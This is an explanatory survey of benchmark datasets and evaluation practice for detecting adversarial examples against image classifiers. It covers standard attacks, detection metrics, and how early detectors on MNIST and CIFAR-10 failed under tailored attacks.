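# Benchmark Datasets for Detecting Adversarial Examples and Attributing Attacks

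## What a test set for adversarial detection contains

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a particular classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is any program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and trucks, messages into spam and ordinary mail, or files into malware and harmless software. Serban, Poll and Visser's *Adversarial Examples* (2018) traces the idea to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing the text of the emails. About a decade later, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by changing it too slightly for a person to notice, and they coined the term.

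Defenders first tried to make classifiers label adversarial inputs correctly, with modest success. Many then turned to detection, in which a second program, the detector, labels each input as clean or adversarial, and the system refuses the adversarial ones. Testing a detector requires correctly labelled inputs of both kinds. Unlike the photographs in an ordinary machine learning dataset, the adversarial inputs have to be manufactured, and the choices made in doing so determine much of the detector's score.

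### How large a change counts

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example in a way that most of the field would accept. Suppose a classifier g correctly puts an image x in class c. A second image z is an adversarial example for g at x if g puts z in a class other than c, the distance between x and z is at most ε (epsilon), and z is a valid image, with every pixel inside the permitted range. The difference z − x is called the perturbation, ε is the limit on its size, and g is called the victim classifier.

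Human eyesight appears nowhere in the definition. Epsilon stands in for it, on the assumption that a small enough change will escape notice, and "small" needs a measure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use, while conceding that none of them matches human perception perfectly. A picture of four grey pixels is enough to show how they differ. Let brightness run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose an attack makes these changes:

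| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Altered | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Perturbation | +0.03 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 |

The L0 measure counts the pixels that changed, so here it is 2. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is here √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.04.

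An epsilon can be interpreted only if its distance measure and scale are known. Computers usually store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so many papers write an L-infinity limit as 8/255, about 0.031, or as 8. The attack above exceeds that limit because its third pixel moved by 0.04. If all 3,072 numbers in a 32-by-32-pixel colour image move by 8/255, the L-infinity size is still 0.031, but the L2 size is about 1.74. An epsilon of 0.5 is therefore a modest allowance under L2, but under L-infinity it is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey.

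### The attacks that recur

A handful of attacks turn up in paper after paper. Most of them rely on the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction and steepness of its effect on the classifier's loss (the number that measures how wrong the answer is). The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

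x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss and y is the correct class. Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. They explain that this crude method works because many small changes add up. If a unit in the network sums n inputs with weights of average size m, the attack can shift its total by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

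The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size and limits each pixel's total change to epsilon. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel by one unit out of 255 per step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in much the same way but starts from a random point inside the permitted region, and projects the image back into that region whenever a step takes it outside. Users often run PGD from several random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

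Other attacks search for the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction, rather than working within a fixed epsilon. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the image, steps to the nearest one, recalculates, and repeats until the class changes. In their comparison, its perturbations were on average about five times smaller than those of FGSM, though the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest. The Carlini-Wagner attack, in its usual L2 form, minimises the squared distance from the original plus a penalty multiplied by a constant, which is chosen by search. The penalty falls as the wrong class's score overtakes the others. A confidence setting determines how far that score must exceed the others, so the same attack can produce images that barely cross the boundary or images well past it.

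Croce and Hein built AutoAttack by combining two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size with FAB, another gradient attack, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients and tries changing square patches at random positions. They wanted a test that needed no tuning, because badly tuned attacks had made many defences look good. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 published papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases.

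### What the attacker knows

An attack that uses gradients needs access to the network's internals. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system and "black-box" for those with little or none, who can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the training data but not the model. An attacker without access to the target's internals can train a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and send the resulting adversarial examples to the target. These transferred attacks often work because separately trained models tend to share mistakes.

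Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish a zero-knowledge adversary, who attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, from a perfect-knowledge adversary, who has the detector's parameters and tries to fool both. The plainer terms are unaware attack and tailored attack, though many papers use "adaptive" for the latter. To tailor an attack, the attacker rewrites the loss so that an input scores well only if the classifier mislabels it and the detector does not flag it. Carlini and Wagner treat the unaware attack as the weakest test, which any worthwhile detector should pass easily.

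A column headed "white-box" in a table of detection results may or may not mean that the attacker knew about the detector. NIST's definition of white-box includes tailored attacks. The survey *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) retested eight detectors, but its white-box attacks assumed knowledge of the classifier and none of the detector.

### Two meanings of "attribution"

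Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. For a photograph, the scores form a kind of heat map. Some detectors use these maps, on the theory that a perturbation disturbs them. Testing these detectors requires the usual label for each input, clean or adversarial, but no labels for individual pixels. It also requires the victim classifier, because the map depends on the classifier as much as on the image. Attackers can use the same kind of calculation. JSMA, an attack described by Aldahdooh and colleagues, ranks pixels by importance and alters only a few of them.

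Attack attribution aims to establish, from an adversarial example, which attack, settings or victim classifier were used to produce it, so its test sets need more specific labels than "adversarial". Nicholson (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, used 17 labels for five attacks, four of them at four values of epsilon each. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) covers the victim model and the attack's settings as well as the attack. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, also estimated the attack parameters used to produce an image. Whoever runs the attack already knows these labels, but they usually cannot be added later to an image of unknown origin.

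### How researchers make a test set

Most "adversarial datasets" in this literature are procedures for generating examples, and many are never released as downloadable files. Each procedure combines a collection of clean inputs, a victim classifier, an attack with its settings, some filter on the results, and a label. Software libraries have made the examples easy to generate. In the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), FGSM is a single function with epsilon as its main setting.

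In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far built their test set in a typical way. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They then used PGD, under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, to attack only the test photographs that the network classified correctly. They aimed each attack at a chosen wrong class and kept 1,000 images that reached it, 100 for each of the ten classes. They repeated the whole process with two more random seeds. Retraining the network changes its gradients, and therefore the adversarial images, even when the rest of the recipe stays the same. Their attack was also tailored to the detector, so the images depended on that too.

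The clean inputs nearly always come from the same few collections:

| Collection | Contents | Image size (pixels) | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 10 | 70,000 |
| SVHN | house-number digits from street photographs | 32 × 32 | 10 | 99,289 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | 10 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects, animals, plants and scenes | 32 × 32 | 100 | 60,000 |
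| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 64 × 64 | 200 | 110,000 with labels |
| ImageNet | photographs | varies; often cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million for training, 50,000 for validation |

These datasets and attacks are old but still in use. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) uses a recent kind of model with CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10 (another ten-class photograph collection), and its five attacks include PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack.

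The label "adversarial" records how an image was made, so it can apply to images that don't fool the classifier. Kurakin and colleagues called every output of their methods an adversarial image, while acknowledging that none of the methods guarantees a misclassification. On the MNIST classifier of Aldahdooh and colleagues, FGSM with an epsilon of 32/255 lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 77.0%, so most of the adversarial digits were still classified correctly. PGD under the same limit lowered accuracy to 19.1%. The same group's Tiny-ImageNet classifier was right about 65% of the time before any attack, which leaves more than a third of the clean images with no correct prediction to overturn. Some papers therefore filter out failed attacks and misclassified clean images, but not all do.

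An image that passes the filter for one model may not be adversarial for another. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with FGSM and got an error rate of 89.4%. When they showed adversarial examples made for that network to a second network, trained to resist such attacks, the error rate was 19.6%. A test set for the second network that reused these examples and labeled them all adversarial would be wrong about roughly four in five, because the network classifies those correctly despite the added noise.

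### Reading the scores

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate or recall, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only attacks that succeeded against the classifier, which is sensible but not universal. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial example scores above a random clean input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

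A detector might give five clean images scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70, and four adversarial images scores of 0.35, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. At a threshold of 0.50, it flags three of the four adversarial images and one of the five clean ones, so its detection rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0%, but also lowers the detection rate to 50%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. It is calculated by pairing every adversarial image with every clean one, and is 0.85 here because the adversarial image has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs.

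It is good practice to fix the detection threshold on clean inputs before the test. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets it on a separate clean collection with a target false positive rate of 2%, then tests on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Test sets are usually balanced this way, but attacks are far rarer in real traffic, and both accuracy and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial) change with the mix. Sample size also matters. The CIFAR-10 tests in *NeuroTrace* (2026) use 200 clean and 200 adversarial items per attack, so a false positive rate of 1% is two images.

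An AUROC also belongs to one recipe. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a single method applied to a single CIFAR-10 classifier scores 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack, 0.888 against Square Attack and 0.880 against FGSM. (The "attribution" of that title is not a score for pixels.)

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be unusable in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report both AUROC and detection rates at fixed false positive rates. Against tailored PGD on CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUROC of 0.79 but caught only 39% of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate and 22% at 1%. Against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack on SVHN, its AUROC was 0.72, well above chance, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught only 2.4% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by flagging inputs at random at the same rate.

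## The first tests on digits and small photographs, up to 2017

Between August 2016 and April 2017, researchers published seven papers on detecting adversarial images or reducing their effect, and several found detection surprisingly easy. Most used MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, because attacking thousands of small images takes little computation. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner retested the proposals with a stronger attack, and most of the high scores fell.

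### What the early papers reported

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ranked by how much the training images vary along them. The amounts of the lowest-ranked patterns hardly differ between clean images. They rescaled the amounts of all the patterns to the same typical size and measured how widely the low-ranked amounts were spread within each image. Against FGSM with a step of 10 units out of 255, this measure gave a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Against an iterative attack, it gave 1.0 on MNIST and about 0.92 or 0.93 on the other two.

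Other groups trained a neural network as a detector. In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained theirs on clean images mixed with attacked copies, and it was over 99% accurate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A CIFAR-10 detector trained on FGSM images with an epsilon of 0.03 caught every image at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. The paper does not report how often the smaller attack still fooled the classifier. A detector trained on FGSM also did badly on JSMA, which alters a few important pixels, and vice versa. Training on both attacks fixed both problems, but this helps only if the defender knows in advance which attacks will be used.

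Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, it detected at least 99.8% of FGSM images at the epsilons they tried and 84% of JSMA images, with a false positive rate of about 0.5%. A version trained only on FGSM detected 9.6% of JSMA images. A version trained on JSMA generalized better, detecting 77% of FGSM images at an epsilon of 0.1 and over 99% at 0.6.

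The same group proposed a statistical test for whole batches, which checks whether a set of images could have come from the same source as the training data. Fifty FGSM digits or a hundred JSMA digits were enough for a confident answer. The test cannot identify which images in a batch are adversarial, and it weakens when an attacker hides a few among many clean ones. Grosse and colleagues also tried both methods on Android malware and medical data.

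In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small detector network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, to work from the classifier's intermediate outputs instead of the pixels. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for those that cut it below 10%. They repeated the test on only ten ImageNet classes to save computing time. The detector reached 85% or more, except against one iterative attack at its smallest epsilon, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a larger epsilon identified the same small perturbations with 78% accuracy, so the images did contain a detectable signal that the first detector had failed to learn.

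Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, used ImageNet photographs throughout. They first applied PCA inside the network and built a detector on the low-ranked patterns, which was more than 99% accurate. They abandoned it because those patterns contribute almost nothing to the classification, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces there without weakening the attack. They replaced it with a cascade of simple classifiers that used summary statistics from successive layers. They also found that slightly blurring an adversarial image often restored the correct answer.

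Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined density with dropout uncertainty. Density is how close an image lies, in the network's last hidden layer, to training images of the class the network assigned it. Dropout uncertainty is how much the network's answers vary when it processes the image repeatedly, here 50 times, with random units switched off. The combination had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN, with randomly noised images counted among the negatives. Their attacks included a version of Carlini-Wagner, which most of the other groups had left out.

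The remaining paper, *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017), by Bhagoji and colleagues, proposed a defence more than a detector. Its main idea was to classify images using only their top-ranked PCA components, so that an attacker would gain nothing by changing the others.

### The same methods against a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner counted ten detection methods in these seven papers and tested them on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their MNIST classifier was 99.4% accurate. For CIFAR-10 they copied the network that Metzen and colleagues had used and reached 91.5% accuracy. They began with unaware attacks, using the L2 version of their own attack to make the classifier assign each image to a chosen wrong class. They also trained several of the detectors on examples from this attack, so unfamiliarity with it cannot explain the results.

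| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse and colleagues) | 98.5% detected | 70% detected at 40% false positives |
| Separate network (Gong and colleagues) | 98% detected | 70% detected at 40% false positives |
| Network on inner layers (Metzen and colleagues) | not reported | 81% detected at 28% false positives |
| First stage of the cascade (Li and Li) | 62% detected at 37% false positives | 56% detected at 40% false positives |
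| Low-ranked PCA patterns (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | works | no detectable difference |
| Batch test (Grosse and colleagues) | fails with 100 images | fails with 10,000 images |
| Density (Feinman and colleagues) | works | fails |
| Dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| Blurring (Li and Li) | corrects 80% of attacks that barely succeed | not reported |

A false positive rate of 40% makes a detector useless in practice. Given 1,000 clean photographs and 10 adversarial ones, it would flag about 400 of the clean ones to catch 7 of the adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner remark that neither Grosse's group nor Gong's had claimed success on CIFAR-10, but this is wrong for Gong's group, whose 99% accuracy covered CIFAR-10 too. The same kind of detector therefore went from nearly perfect to useless on CIFAR-10 when the attack changed, although the victim classifier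 changed as well.

For the detector from Metzen and colleagues, part of an equally large apparent drop in performance comes from reporting false positives separately. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it, it caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA attacks, and 81% of Carlini-Wagner attacks at a 28% false positive rate. Those last two figures give an accuracy of 76.5% on a balanced test set, not far below the 80% that Metzen's group had reported for harder attacks. Carlini and Wagner also found the detector hard to train, and their figures are for the best version they managed.

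Carlini and Wagner's results for the full cascade need more caution. They report false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, and they describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage flags it. In the cascade Li and Li describe, an image passes as soon as one stage classifies it as normal, so each further stage can only lower the false positive rate. The first-stage figures in the table don't depend on this difference, and they are already poor. However, Carlini and Wagner did not rerun the detector on ImageNet, where Li and Li had tested it, and relied instead on earlier evidence that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

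On CIFAR-10, the density signal reversed. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image looked more typical of its new, wrong class than the original had looked of its own. Feinman and colleagues had found instead that density fell in 92% of cases with the L0 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which changes few pixels but may change them a lot. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was also weaker, at 82.6% accuracy. Either difference could explain the reversal, and neither experiment separates their effects.

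Unlike the other methods in the table, dropout uncertainty did better on photographs than on digits, so MNIST is not always the easier of the two. The 95% is hard to compare with the other results because Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate for it. It may also depend on an attack that stops just past the boundary between classes. When Feinman and colleagues ran the basic iterative method well beyond that point on CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose in only 4% of the images. In nearly all the others, the network's predictions were at least as stable for the wrong class as they had been for the original one. Density fell in almost 99% of these cases, which is why the two measurements worked better together.

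### The blank border around MNIST digits

The perfect PCA scores on MNIST have the simplest explanation of all the early results. Each MNIST image has a small digit in the middle of a 28-by-28 grid, and the surrounding pixels are zero. Pixels near the edge are therefore black in almost every clean image, whichever digit it shows.

PCA ranks patterns by how much they vary, so patterns made of blank border pixels rank last. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore 784 patterns. Carlini and Wagner found that the last 74 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images. The detector from Hendrycks and Gimpel uses only the patterns from the 700th onwards, so on MNIST it depends almost entirely on the border.

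Attacks generally treat the border like the rest of the image. FGSM cannot make a black border pixel any darker, but where the gradient points towards a brighter pixel, it turns the black slightly grey. The rescaling step then greatly magnifies the change. If a pattern in the middle of the image has a standard deviation of 0.4 across clean digits, an attack that shifts it by 0.04 moves it a tenth of a standard deviation, which is lost among the ordinary differences in handwriting. For a border pattern with a standard deviation of 0.000001, the same shift is 40,000 standard deviations. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that every FGSM digit lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average on their measure. They called this remarkable, but a distance that large is also a warning of something odd in the data.

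The difference the detector found between the clean and adversarial test images was real, but it came from how MNIST was prepared. A rule that flagged any image with a grey smudge at the edge would probably have scored about as well. An attacker can evade both the detector and such a rule by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Grosse and colleagues had already noted that MNIST's border pixels are barely used, and wondered whether this partly explained why their defence worked better on MNIST than on malware.

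Carlini and Wagner found no detectable PCA difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border, and concluded that the method works only on MNIST. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had scored 1.0 and 0.928 on CIFAR-10 with their own attacks, and a border artefact cannot explain those scores. Their larger perturbations probably can. An FGSM step of 10/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of up to about 2.2, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed an average of only 0.169 against the undefended network. A large perturbation leaves traces in the low-ranked patterns of a photograph that a small one apparently does not. On MNIST, even the small perturbations were detectable, because any change to a blank border is abnormal.

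The study gives good evidence that a high score on MNIST may not predict performance on photographs. It gives weaker evidence about the reason, because Carlini and Wagner changed the network as well as the images. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) came closer to isolating the effect of the data. It examined adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Training and testing on images altered in ways that preserved their meaning could significantly change how well the classifier resisted attack, while accuracy on unattacked images was not sensitive in this way. The result concerns classifiers, not detectors, but it supports the suspicion that overlooked properties of a dataset can decide the outcome of a robustness test.

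### Attacks that take the detector into account

Carlini and Wagner then tailored an attack to each of the ten methods, and all ten methods failed. When a detector used a second network, they combined that network with the classifier into one function with an eleventh output for "adversarial", and ran their usual attack on it. Any resulting image that the combined function assigned to one of the ten ordinary classes had fooled the classifier and passed the detector. This attack worked every time against the methods of Grosse and Gong.

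The detection rate is uninformative when an attack nearly always succeeds, so Carlini and Wagner measured how much more the attacker had to change the image. On MNIST, the average L2 distance rose from 2.05 with no defence to 2.26 against Grosse's extra class and 2.31 against Gong's network. On CIFAR-10, Metzen's detector raised it from 0.169 to 0.227, a 34% increase, but the change was still invisible. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five of the ten methods made the attacker's job no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. Density was one of the more effective methods on MNIST, where it raised the distance to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the alterations. Dropout uncertainty made the attacker change CIFAR-10 images about five times as much, but the results still looked normal.

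Withholding the detector's parameters did not help much either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data equally between the attacker and the defender, and had the attacker build a copy of Grosse's defence to practise on. The resulting images fooled the original defence 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than the same procedure required with no defence in place.

Some of the early groups had tried tailored attacks themselves, with mixed results. A defence may survive such an attack only because the attack was badly designed. Hendrycks and Gimpel required their iterative attack to keep an image's PCA measure within one standard deviation of the clean average. Under this constraint, the attack produced no adversarial digits and failed on 92% of CIFAR-10 images, which they took as a sign that the detector was hard to evade. Carlini and Wagner evaded it by confining the perturbation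 to the top-ranked patterns. Their first attack on dropout uncertainty also went badly, with the detector still catching 60% of attempts. They then rewrote the loss so that the image had to fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and the success rate rose to 98%.

Metzen and colleagues had more success breaking their own detector. Their tailored attack reduced the detector's accuracy to near chance while keeping the classifier's below 30%. After they retrained the detector against such attacks, its accuracy stayed above 70% at every setting they tried. Carlini and Wagner's study does not cover this retrained detector.

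The tailored attacks succeeded on both digits and photographs, against detectors that had little in common, so they exposed weaknesses in the detectors rather than a quirk of MNIST. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found a property that adversarial examples must have and ordinary images lack. Ten failures cannot prove that no such property exists, but they show that the differences these groups had measured were side effects of particular attacks, which an attacker who knew about them could avoid.

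### Their advice on testing

Carlini and Wagner ended by recommending that researchers test against the strongest known attacks, treat FGSM and JSMA as a first check at most, and attack their own detectors with full knowledge of how they work. They admitted that this advice might look obvious, but said that most of the papers they had examined followed none of it.

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a detector. One with 60% accuracy could be very useful if it never flags a clean image and still catches a fair share of attacks, or worthless if it reaches that accuracy by flagging nearly everything. They asked for both detection and false positive rates, and in particular the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. None of the figures in the table above meets that standard.

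They advised against relying on MNIST alone. Methods previously tested only on MNIST tended to fail on CIFAR-10, sometimes even against FGSM. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test for the time being, but expected that better defences would eventually need a harder one, such as ImageNet.

They also asked researchers to publish their code. They could not get the code for seven of the ten methods, even after writing to the researchers, and had to rebuild those detectors from the published descriptions. The exact numbers are therefore somewhat uncertain, since a rebuilt detector may be worse than the original.

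## The standard recipe and the first shared benchmarks, 2018 to 2022

Each of the 2017 papers tested its detector differently. Over the next few years, many researchers adopted a common procedure, taken largely from Feinman and colleagues. It specifies which images to attack and what to compare them with, but not the classifier, the attack or the attack's settings. Two papers can therefore follow it and still report very different scores for the same detector.

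### The recipe

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 test images, a classifier that gets 90% of them right, and an attack that works 95% of the time.

1. Discard the images that the classifier already gets wrong. This leaves 9,000.
2. Attack each remaining image and keep only the successes. This leaves 8,550 adversarial examples.
3. Make a noisy control for each one, by adding random noise to the clean original until the change is as large as the attack's perturbation. There are now 8,550 triples of clean, noisy and adversarial images, or 25,650 images in all.
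4. Split the triples, for instance 70% for training the detector and 30% for testing it. That gives 5,985 triples and 2,565 triples.
5. Train the detector to separate the adversarial images from the other two kinds, then score it on the test triples. It has to pick out 2,565 adversarial images from among 5,130 clean and noisy ones.

Papers vary the details. Some keep the failed attacks, some leave out the noisy images, and the training share ranges from 10% to 80%.

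### What the choices do to the score

Feinman and colleagues justified the first step by arguing that nobody needs to attack an image that the classifier already gets wrong. But the step also removes those images from the clean test images, and they are probably the blurred or unusual ones that a detector is most likely to flag by mistake. If a detector flags 5% of the 9,000 correctly classified images and 30% of the 1,000 discarded ones, its reported false positive rate is 5%, but its rate in use would be 7.5%.

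How much discarding failed attacks changes the measured detection rate depends partly on how often the attack succeeds. If a detector catches 90% of successful attacks and 20% of failed ones, keeping the failures lowers its detection rate from 90% to 86.5% when the attack succeeds 95% of the time, and to 55% when it succeeds half the time. But failed attacks are not always harder to detect. A failed FGSM image has been changed as much as a successful one, so a detector that responds to the change may flag both.

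The filter also leaves a different set of images for each attack. On Aldahdooh and colleagues' MNIST classifier, FGSM at 32/255 would succeed on roughly 2,200 of the 10,000 test digits, and PGD at the same limit would succeed on nearly 8,000. A test on the FGSM successes therefore covers only the digits that were easiest to attack.

The noisy controls guard against a detector that flags any disturbed image, and they make the test harder. In Feinman's MNIST experiments, the FGSM image had higher dropout uncertainty than its clean original in 92.2% of cases, but higher uncertainty than the noisy copy in only 79.5%. A paper that leaves out the noisy images will tend to report better scores.

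Random noise of the same overall size as an adversarial perturbation can still be distributed differently across pixels. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by exactly epsilon, whereas Gaussian noise of the same size moves some pixels hardly at all and about a third of them by more than epsilon. A detector could rely on that difference alone. Random noise can also cause classification errors. On SVHN, Feinman's classifier was 92.2% accurate on clean images and 79.2% on noisy ones, so it misclassified a fair number of the images labelled "not adversarial".

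Two of the three images in each triple count as negatives, so a detector that never flags anything is 66.7% accurate. A single false positive rate can also mislead, because it averages the clean and noisy images. A detector that flags 2% of clean images and 20% of noisy ones has a false positive rate of 11%.

Splitting the images by triple rather than individually keeps copies of one photograph from landing in both the training and test sets. If a researcher shuffled all 25,650 images and then split them 70/30, about 91% of the test images would have at least one other version of the same photograph in the training set. This overlap could raise or lower a detector's score. A detector that compares each input with stored clean images could flag an adversarial image because a near-duplicate was on file, a clue that a real defender would rarely have. One that memorises pictures along with their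 labels might score worse than it should, because it could mistake the adversarial copy for the clean one.

The leak inflates detection scores when there are many attacks per photograph. With one clean copy and fifteen adversarial ones, a detector that recognises the photograph can label it "adversarial" and nearly always be right. The fix is to divide the source images into training and test sets before attacking them, or at least to keep all versions of one source in the same set, as TCAB, a later collection of attacked texts, does with its source texts.

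### From density to LID and Mahalanobis distance

Feinman and colleagues trained one detector on four pooled attacks, using the classifier's training images, and tested it on images the classifier had not seen. Two papers from 2018 also compared clean, noisy and adversarial images but changed the measurement and the train/test split.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, objected that the neighbourhoods of two points can be equally dense but still very different. They measured how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet takes in four times as many points, while doubling the radius of a ball in three dimensions takes in eight times as many. The growth rate therefore gives a number of dimensions for the area around a point, called its local intrinsic dimensionality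 (LID). They expected LID to be higher around adversarial examples because a perturbation can push an image in any of a great many directions off the surface where ordinary images lie.

To estimate LID at an input x, they took the distances r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_k from x to its k nearest neighbours among ordinary images, and computed

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]⁻¹

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. In the second case, no neighbour is close and all four are at almost the same distance, which is typical of spaces with many dimensions.

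Ma and colleagues made this estimate at every layer of the network, using the layer's outputs in place of pixels, and combined the results with logistic regression. The neighbours came from random batches of 100 images, with k at 20 or 30, so the region treated as local covered a fifth or more of each batch. They discarded misclassified images and set aside 20% of the rest for testing before running the attacks, so no photograph could appear in both the training and test sets. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.989 against the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.824 against a version of FGSM. Feinman's density and uncertainty measures together scored 0.938 and 0.704 on the same images.

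Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, did without neighbours. They averaged the network's inner outputs f(x) over the training images of each class c to get a centre μ_c. They also computed a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much those outputs vary within a class and how they vary together. The score is

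M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, negated so that ordinary images score high. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in outputs that normally vary little between images. If two uncorrelated outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance for the first and 25 for the second.

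Lee and colleagues also used logistic regression to combine the layers, but they trained it on only 10% of the test images and kept the other 90% for testing. This is harder than an 80/20 split in one respect, because the detector has far fewer examples to learn from.

### Training on one attack and testing on others

Because a defender rarely knows which attack is coming, both 2018 papers added an unseen-attack test, which trained the detector only on FGSM images. The table below shows Lee and colleagues' AUROCs for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the score after training on the tested attack, then the score after training on FGSM.

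| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and classifier confidence | 0.823 / 0.162 | 0.811 / 0.768 | 0.559 / 0.563 |
| LID | 0.963 / 0.954 | 0.885 / 0.719 | 0.822 / 0.775 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.996 / 0.989 | 0.916 / 0.781 | 0.958 / 0.939 |

An AUROC of 0.162 is much worse than chance and means the detector usually ranked BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones. As in Feinman's tests, BIM can leave a classifier very sure of the wrong class, so a rule learned on FGSM may reverse the ranking. Ma and colleagues had seen the same reversal when their dropout-uncertainty detector, trained on single-step attacks, had an AUROC of 0.027 against a 50-step version of BIM.

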